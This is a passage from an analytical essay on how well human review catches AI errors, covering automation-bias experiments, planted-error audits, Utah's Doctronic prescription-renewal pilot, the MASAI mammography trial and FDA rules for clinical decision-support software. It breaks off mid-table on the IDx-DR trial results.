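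Both sides would judge human oversight by whether it works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but accept that a badly designed version can create an illusion of control and leave people with responsibility they have no power to exercise. Their test is whether oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Green wants agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit the evidence to public review. An agency that had measured how often its reviewers catch AI errors and published the result would largely satisfy both.

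### Remedies that researchers have tested

Advice on improving human review is more common than evidence that it works. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), which surveys other literature reviews on the subject, found that they mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well those remedies work. Some remedies do have experimental support.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an institution that lets its staff choose the design may lose the benefit.

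Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's output may still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and could then revise their ratings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they did so about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves as because it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Schoeffer and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that people will cling to their first answer. The main advantage of deciding first is that the reviewer has already searched for whatever the AI might leave out. But the institution still pays someone to do the whole task, so the method suits a hospital that wants fewer errors better than a bank that wants to save labour.

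Explanations do not reliably help reviewers spot bad AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked more than 450 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant benefit from explanations in most studies, although one experiment on detecting deception did find a benefit.

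*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) suggests that a language model's written explanations can help physicians verify a diagnosis. Explanations seem most likely to help when they make the output easier to check, as when a contract tool points to the clause behind each extracted term. A persuasive argument that is no easier to check than the conclusion may only increase trust. An explanation of the system's findings also won't reveal anything it overlooked.

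**Withholding doubtful outputs.** The clinicians in the MRI experiment saw a confidence figure and a warning colour beside each diagnosis. The researchers had told them not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses, but some did. Using the existing results, the researchers then estimated what would have happened if the system had shown no diagnosis for the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading events would have fallen by 41.7%, corrections by only 3.2%, and overall errors by 8.6%. The researchers did not test this on new readings. In simulations, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) found that withholding predictions helped when the human was the better performer but not when the AI was.

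**Planted errors.** An institution can measure its reviewers' detection rate by mixing outputs with known errors into the ones they review. Airports have long done something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then notifies screeners whether they spotted the weapon.

Planting errors is much cheaper than waiting for real ones. If the bank plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 60, it knows their detection rate to within about ten percentage points, and the reviews cost $2,000. To find 100 natural errors at a 2% error rate, it would need people to redo about 5,000 contracts, which would cost $300,000. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Reviewers who catch every altered date may still miss every omitted term, so the bank should plant both and report the results separately. It also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers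 miss before someone acts on them.

The share of cases with planted errors matters as well, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers. A bank that plants errors in a third of contracts would therefore probably overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch on a normal day. Review may also become less effective as AI systems improve and errors become rarer.

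**Limits on workload.** Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated engine-control system in a simple flight simulation. Those who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many of the system's failures, while those who only monitored it caught nearly all of them. *Check the box!* (2023) found that the quality of people's decisions in personnel selection depended on how intensively they verified an AI system's recommendations. These results support giving reviewers fewer cases and fewer competing duties. But a cap on cases will help only if reviewers spend the extra time checking. In the MRI experiment, clinicians averaged 14.0 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it.

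**Training on wrong cases.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with help from an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but still not thoroughly enough. In the Beijing study, clinicians also saw examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand, but still showed automation bias. So did participants in the language-model trial after a 20-hour course, though everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Training probably helps somewhat, and an institution can measure how much by planting errors in AI outputs before and after training and comparing how many its reviewers catch.

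### What happens to the reviewers' own skill

These remedies assume that reviewers can do the task. If they stop practising it, they may get worse at it and become less able to recognise a wrong output. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

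*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The study compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations from the three months after. There were 1,443 in total, all done without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for other differences between the examinations.

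The most likely alternative explanation is that something else changed at the same time. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed before and after its introduction. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become less vigilant without the prompts, which might be easier to reverse.

Even if the decline is real, AI could still be worth using. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, a similar kind of AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic gains those 14.4 points whenever the AI is on and loses 6 whenever it is off, its average detection rate rises as long as it uses the AI in more than about 29% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the two studies had very different baselines, but it suggests that lost skill matters less for a clinic that uses AI nearly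 all the time than for one that uses it occasionally.

That calculation leaves out the doctor's role as a check on the AI. A clinic that always uses the AI still depends on the doctor to notice growths it doesn't highlight, and the detection rate with AI won't show whether the doctor's own ability is declining. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regularly testing clinicians without AI and tracking how often they disagree with it, though nobody has shown that these measures would give enough warning. The problem is harder with new staff. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, and trainees who always read with AI may never get the unaided practice that made their experienced colleagues harder to mislead.

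## What can replace human review of every case?

Checking every output costs money even when the outputs are right, and the experiments on reviewers show that they still miss many errors. An institution can instead check outputs after acting on them, check only a sample, pass only the doubtful ones to a person, ask a second judge, or use software to test whatever software can test. Some of these methods stop an error before it does harm, while others only reveal it afterwards.

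On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office published a draft bill defining "meaningful review" of AI in medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for each patient before the patient receives it, and have the authority to change or reject it. The bill would not count checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete, or letting an output go ahead unless the clinician objects. It would also exclude review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

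| Check | What it can stop | What it only discovers or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Any error the reviewer recognises | Misses errors the reviewer can't see |
| Review afterwards | Repeats of the error, and harm that takes time to develop | Discovers the original error after someone has acted on it |
| Random sampling | Repeats, if the institution fixes the cause | Discovers errors in the sample, and only estimates how many there are elsewhere |
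| Escalation | Errors in doubtful cases, if the person decides them correctly | Misses errors the system makes confidently |
| Second independent judge | Errors on which the two judges disagree, if the second rules in time | Misses errors that both make |
| Mechanical checking | Every breach of the rule it tests | Misses everything the rule leaves out |

A late check can prevent more harm when the harm develops slowly. A doctor who reviews a 90-day prescription the next morning can phone the patient when they have taken only one tablet. If a payment is reviewed after it has left the bank, it may be too late to recover the money.

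### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah plans to use all of these checks on a single system, some of them only in later phases. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription for $4. American law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" that lets it waive rules temporarily to test a product. The company's argument for the pilot, as reported by Medical Economics (2026), is that patients facing a long wait to see a doctor may go without their blood pressure medicine, which makes a stroke or heart attack more likely.

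The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the version the parties signed in October 2025. It allows the system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The permitted list has about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

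Utah's list of drugs that the AI system may renew leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But the list still includes some drugs that call for blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that one of them, the thyroid drug levothyroxine, needs blood tests to be used safely. The memorandum proposed requiring a recent blood test before the system renews another, the diuretic chlorthalidone. The state has since removed flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, from the list.

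A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software matches the name and the drug, then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the appropriate lab tests. It then recommends renewal or escalates the case. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist is told that the renewal came from an AI system. A language model also reviews every conversation.

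Part 3C of the company's safety protocol sets out three phases of review by doctors:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

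The signed agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 cases in the second phase, but some accounts differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes random sampling of about 10% starting right after the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second phase.

The state later lengthened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If these are the groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. This is an improvement because 250 mostly routine renewals of blood pressure pills would have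 revealed little about renewals of blood thinners.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

Part 3C lists what the company has to measure in each phase. Phase one covers the share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with the AI, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed.

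Part 3C sets no thresholds for these measures, such as the rate of agreement that would let the pilot advance or the number of unsafe renewals that would send it back a phase. The state can still stop the pilot, because the agreement lets either the office or the company end it at any time for any reason. The office can also demand a plan if the company fails to meet its obligations, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But officials would be using their own judgment after seeing the results, which is easier to dispute than a threshold set in advance.

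Utah's newer pilots do set numeric thresholds for moving beyond full human review. In those that let AI diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne, two doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only if the doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the system has caught every case its rules should block. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review. The office's general description of its clinical pilots also mentions a numeric agreement rate, but Doctronic's part 3C doesn't include one.

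### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

For every 100 cases, this means:

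| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 66 |
| First doctor objects, second approves | 4 |
| Both doctors object | 2 |
| AI escalates, appropriately | 19 |
| AI escalates unnecessarily | 9 |

The company's doctors supplied these judgments. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The best available evidence is a later set of company data that journalists obtained from the state, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Since 72% of all requests would be about 1,670, far more than the AI completed, the 72% is probably a share of some smaller group, such as requests that passed the identity and prescription checks. Even with 600 recommendations, the 91% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, and with 100 it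 would be nearly six.

Doctronic prefers to cite 97%, the share of renewals that at least one of the two doctors approved. This measure is lenient because the second doctor sees only the renewals that the first one questioned, so a second opinion can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose each doctor would approve 30% of unsafe renewals. If the two doctors' mistakes were independent, 51% of unsafe renewals would count as appropriate. Requiring both doctors to approve, as in the acne pilot, would reduce this to 9%.

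The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention that their kidneys had begun to fail, a doctor could reasonably approve the renewal, and the statistics would count a dangerous prescription as a success. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (2026), by Jaiswal and colleagues, criticizes the escalation rules on similar grounds, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

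The state gave a more favourable account in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. It reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the system tended to be overcautious. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark for a task with no set of correct answers to check against. But the company can change how cautious the system is. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals. The existing agreement rates would then describe an older version.

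About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. By September, 13 renewals had raised safety concerns and drawn objections from both doctors. If these came from the fewer than 600 completed requests, they made up more than 2%. Phase one stopped these renewals, but phase two would have found them only after the prescriptions had gone out. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

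### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live. In their letter, they argued that a refill is a clinical decision, since someone has to check each time whether the drug still works and look for side effects and new drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

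The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The department invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

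This reply defends phase one well, but the board's objection applies mainly to phases two and three, when patients would get their medicine before any doctor had looked at the case. The office gave a better answer in its May memorandum, where it conceded that medical records matter most for chronic illness, which is what the pilot treats, and that a record of dispensed drugs is a poor substitute for them. But it argued that ordinary refills often rely on no more information than that. Busy clinics approve them in batches, telehealth doctors renew drugs for strangers, and Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

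The office therefore proposed that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but let them refuse both. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. The office also proposed that patients taking any of three drugs that prevent clots answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and that any positive answer go to a doctor. These safeguards are sensible, although they rely on patients noticing and reporting the right things.

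Neither side has evidence on whether patients who use the system end up healthier or sicker than similar patients who go to a clinic. The system's agreement with doctors can't settle that, because part of the board's complaint is that a quick look by a doctor would not be enough either.

Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. It had completed fewer than 600 requests by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached the 250 needed for phase two, and most of the list could not yet have qualified.

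The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the state extended it. The office's FAQ says only that any continuation would be its own decision. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running under a sandbox agreement, which suggests an extension but doesn't confirm one. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah has meanwhile approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review. Under the draft bill, all such systems would have to stay in the sandbox.

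### How much a sample reveals

If Doctronic reaches phase three, its safety record will depend heavily on small samples. At the volume of its first nine months, the AI would complete fewer than 67 renewals a month, and a 10% sample would contain six or seven. If 2% of renewals were wrong, a sample of seven would have only a 13% chance of including an error. The chance of finding errors depends on the number of cases sampled, so a rule that fixes only the percentage would provide little information about a small programme.

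Suppose instead that the reviewers check 100 cases. With a true error rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

and at 2% it is about 87%. It may seem that one error is therefore a sign of the worse system. But the chance of seeing *exactly* one is almost the same for both.

| Errors among 100 sampled cases | If the true rate is 0.5% | If the true rate is 2% |
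|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 13% |
| One | 30% | 27% |
| Two | 8% | 27% |
| Three or more | 1% | 32% |

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still think so after seeing one error. A sample with no errors is more informative, because the better system is more than four times as likely to produce it.

The institution could decide in advance to suspend the system after three errors. This rule would hardly ever suspend the better system, but it would also miss the worse one about two times in three. With 500 cases and a limit of six errors, it would wrongly suspend the better system about 4% of the time and catch the worse one about 93% of the time. An institution that can't review 500 cases a month can combine the reviews from several months, but it would then detect problems later.

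Reviewers also miss errors in the cases they sample. If they catch 60% of them, a 2% error rate will look like 1.2%. Even reviewers who caught every error could correct only the cases they sampled. In a programme with 1,000 renewals a month, 20 of them wrong, a 5% sample would contain one wrong renewal on average, and the other 19 patients would keep taking the medicine.

A single error can still be very useful if someone investigates its cause. An overlooked drug interaction in one prescription renewal is little evidence of the overall error rate, but it may lead the institution to search its files for every other patient on the same two drugs. Samples should be random if the aim is to estimate an error rate, and the supplier should not choose them. If the aim is to find faults, reviewers should look more closely at new drugs, unusual patients and cases where an error would do the most damage.

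### Deciding who gets a second reader

The best evidence that an institution can safely reduce human review comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low and medium scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI mostly replaced the second reader.

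Screening with this arrangement found more cancers and needed much less reading. But a higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers, because some of the additional cancers it found might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

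| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. A large increase in interval cancers is therefore unlikely, which a screening service needs to know before it gives up the second reader. The trial doesn't prove that AI support prevents interval cancers.

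This is much stronger evidence than Utah has. The researchers randomly chose which women got AI-supported reading, then waited two years to see who developed cancer instead of asking whether doctors agreed with the software. The main limitation is that the trial used one AI system in one Swedish screening programme with experienced readers. The trial also doesn't support leaving the low-risk mammograms unread, since a radiologist looked at all of them.

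### Using a second AI as the judge

A second AI system is much cheaper than a second radiologist. Suppose a bank has two models extract due dates from the same 10,000 loan contracts, and a person looks at each contract where the models disagree. The first model gets 200 dates wrong. If the second is wrong on a random 5% of contracts, it will be wrong on only about 10 of those 200, and it might give the same wrong date as the first on three of those 10. The person would look at about 700 contracts instead of 10,000, and would see 197 of the first model's 200 errors.

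But the two models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a badly scanned page or an ambiguous clause can mislead both. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the contracts the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong date in 60% of those, the rate of shared wrong answers that Kim, Garg and colleagues found. Then 60 errors will pass unnoticed instead of three. In either case, the bank would see the models agree on well over 90% of contracts.

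Buying the second model from another supplier may help somewhat, but giving it different evidence probably helps more. Doctronic's language-model reviewer can detect that the AI ignored a side effect the patient mentioned, but however capable it is, it can't detect an abnormal blood test that appears nowhere in the conversation. A weaker system with access to the laboratory results might catch more of the dangerous renewals.

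An institution can measure how much the second judge adds by planting errors, as it can with human reviewers, or by having people check some of the cases on which the two systems agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss cases where both make the same error.

### Proofs and matters of judgment

Software can check some outputs without any need for judgment. It can confirm that a cited case exists, that a renewed dose matches the previous one, or that a drug is on the permitted list. If the check and its data are correct, it stops every breach of its rule, however many cases it handles.

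Formal verification extends this to whole programs. Someone states a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own", in a mathematical language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the code has that property. A small program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects any proof with a false one, so it doesn't matter how skilled or careful the proof's author is. The institution has to trust the checker and the statement of the property, but not the AI.

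Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most uses. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

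A proof covers only what somebody specified. For one library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't rule out faults on larger inputs or, because they apply to single-threaded programs, faults that arise when several threads run at once. A program proven free of memory errors can also calculate the wrong answer. For example, a bank's software could be memory-safe and still charge every customer the wrong interest rate.

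A bank that relies on a proof therefore still needs people to check that the proved statement captures what the bank cares about and that the verified version of the code is the one in use. This takes far less work than reviewing every output, and it has to be repeated only when the code or the requirement changes. If an AI system also wrote the statement, this review is the most important safeguard left, because the proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

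Much professional work has no such statement to prove. Judging research is one example, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI systems can do it. Each system had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. The estimate for humans was 77%, so even a knowledgeable person would disagree with the labels on almost one pair in four.

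With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have done little better than chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Wang reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Systems of the same generation can write proofs that would once have taken experts years, so an institution can't infer from a model's success on checkable work that it will be a good judge of anything else.

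How often human experts match the labels limits what any reviewer can achieve here. If three experts each matched the labels 77% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would match the labels about 87% of the time. A funding agency could pay for three reviews, but it would only get a more stable opinion, and it might take years to find out whether the research it chose was any good.

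## How do medical regulators set the conditions?

Utah negotiates its conditions with one company at a time, but the FDA has to set them for all medical software sold in the US. It starts from *intended use*, the purpose for which a company offers its product. Software that scans a retina is a medical device if it is meant to look for disease, but not if it is meant to unlock a door. The agency applied the same principle to generative AI in its August 2026 discussion paper, writing that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as the consultancy Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

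The FDA may therefore treat the same model differently depending on how it is used. Suppose a model estimates the risk of future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If it gives a doctor that estimate to consider, the FDA does not intend to regulate it. If it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA oversees, and the company will often need the agency's clearance before selling it. If it advises patients instead of doctors, it also meets the definition of a device.

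### Four criteria for exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a device. The exclusion applies only to software that meets all four of the law's criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | What the law requires | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | Software that looks for tumours in a scan |
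| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or guidelines | Software that uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| Recommendations | It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations | Software that tells a patient how much insulin to take |
| Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation, and the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it | A stroke alarm that calls for immediate action |

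None of these criteria sets a minimum accuracy. An AI system that reads mammograms, like the one in the MASAI trial, would be a device in the US because it analyses images, no matter how carefully radiologists checked its output. Software that works from the radiologist's written report can qualify for exemption. Similarly, a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern.

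### What changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a risk score for a specific disease, or a single answer instead of a list of options. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

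On 6 January 2026, the FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic, and software that directs patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon. The policy doesn't cover the same advice for back pain after an injury, when a patient may need immediate treatment.

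This change is reasonable because a list padded with bad options doesn't help the doctor when only one treatment makes sense. But the guidance doesn't explain how to establish that only one option is appropriate, and that may be what the doctor wants help with. If the software wrongly rules out every antibiotic but one, the doctor will see no sign that there were others to choose from.

The exemption for single recommendations is also less secure than the exemption in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that software that gives a single recommendation still fails the criterion on recommendations, so the FDA can later decide to enforce it. They also note that the agency made these changes without public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

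The FDA also moved its discussion of urgent decisions from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. Gonzalez and Newberger think this changes nothing in practice, because urgent software was already a device. But the move does limit the new policy, which applies only to software that fails the recommendations criterion alone. Software that gives a single urgent recommendation is still a device, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for it. There is no fixed time limit for deciding what is too urgent to review. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might still leave enough time for review.

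### Can a clinician review the basis of a language model's answer?

To satisfy the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what information it needs, and of what quality
- in plain language, how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- for each patient, which facts bear on the recommendation and which are missing or unexpected

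A maker can use another approach if it also enables independent review. In one FDA example, software ranks depression treatments by comparing a patient's record with a database of clinical studies. It fails this test because doctors can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match their patient. In another, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because, among other things, doctors can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used or what most influenced its advice.

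At the March briefing, the official said in response to a question that language models may qualify if they sufficiently enable a professional to review the basis of a recommendation. This answer only restates the criterion and leaves unclear whether "basis" means the evidence that supports a recommendation or the process that produced it.

A doctor can't review how a language model reaches an answer. The model calculates with billions of numbers, and the explanation it writes may not describe those calculations. If the law required doctors to review them, probably no language model could qualify. The FDA's recommendations mostly concern supporting evidence, which a doctor can review if the software presents it well.

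Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a patient with pneumonia. One tool replies with a confident paragraph. Another names the drug, links to the relevant passage in a guideline, lists the facts it took from the patient's record, and warns that it found no recent test of kidney function. There is a much stronger case for exempting the second tool, because the doctor can check whether the guideline and the listed facts support the choice.

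Even with the second tool, the doctor has to read the record to find out what was left out, such as an allergy mentioned in an old letter. Given enough time, a clinician can therefore review the evidence a language model presents, but often can't confirm that the output accounts for everything important.

The maker may also know little about how the underlying model was trained, since developers of general-purpose models rarely disclose all their data. But the maker can still test its finished product on different groups of patients and give doctors the results.

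Another weakness is that the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, not whether doctors actually catch its mistakes. The FDA recognises the danger of automation bias and cites it as a reason to be strict about urgent decisions. But it recommends no particular usability test. It may ask for evidence if it doubts that software qualifies, which a maker could get by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many of them doctors reject. The exemption relies on the doctor as the main safeguard, yet makers don't routinely have to show the FDA that doctors catch the software's mistakes.

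### Seven steps for evidence in drug applications

The FDA takes a different approach when a drug company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its January 2025 draft guidance, the source of the two invented drugs described earlier, sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. The central idea, *model risk*, combines two ratings:

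- *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the decision, compared with other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, whatever role the model plays in it.

The FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction, shows how the steps work.

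1. The company defines the question, which is which trial participants can safely go home after a dose.
2. It defines the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from their characteristics and laboratory results, and nothing else will inform the decision.
3. It assesses the model risk. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high.
4. It plans how to establish that the model is credible, including what data it will use and what results it will accept. The higher the risk, the stricter these criteria should be.
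5. It carries out the plan.
6. It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate for this use. The FDA may disagree.

The FDA's example stops after the third step, but we can continue it with invented numbers. Suppose the company decides that no more than 1% of the participants it sends home may have the reaction. It tests the model on an earlier trial in which everyone stayed in hospital. The model rates 150 people as low risk, and none of them had the reaction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, so the model isn't yet adequate. The company would need about 300 people rated low risk, none of whom had the reaction.

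The FDA says the company could then collect more data, test more rigorously, add safeguards, try another kind of model, or narrow or abandon the proposed use. It could also base the decision partly on other evidence, such as a doctor's examination. This would reduce the model's influence but not the consequence of a mistake, so the risk might fall from high to medium, as it did for Drug B's vials.

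How much a doctor's review reduces the AI model's influence on a decision depends on what the doctor adds. A doctor who examines the participant brings new evidence, but one who sees only the model's score may simply approve it. The FDA therefore wants companies to test how well the person and the AI perform together when a person takes part in the decision.

The guidance was still a draft as of 18 October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). Even a final version would not bind companies, which could use another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, or to save time on internal work that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies.

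### A device that decides without a human reader

The Hospitalist reported that in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy that has progressed beyond the mild stage. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or reports that it found no retinopathy beyond that stage. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

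The company set minimum results before running a trial with 900 people in primary care. Expert readers judged the images independently. The University of Iowa (2018) gives the counts.

| | Minimum set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease whom the system flagged | 85% | 173 of 198 (87%) |
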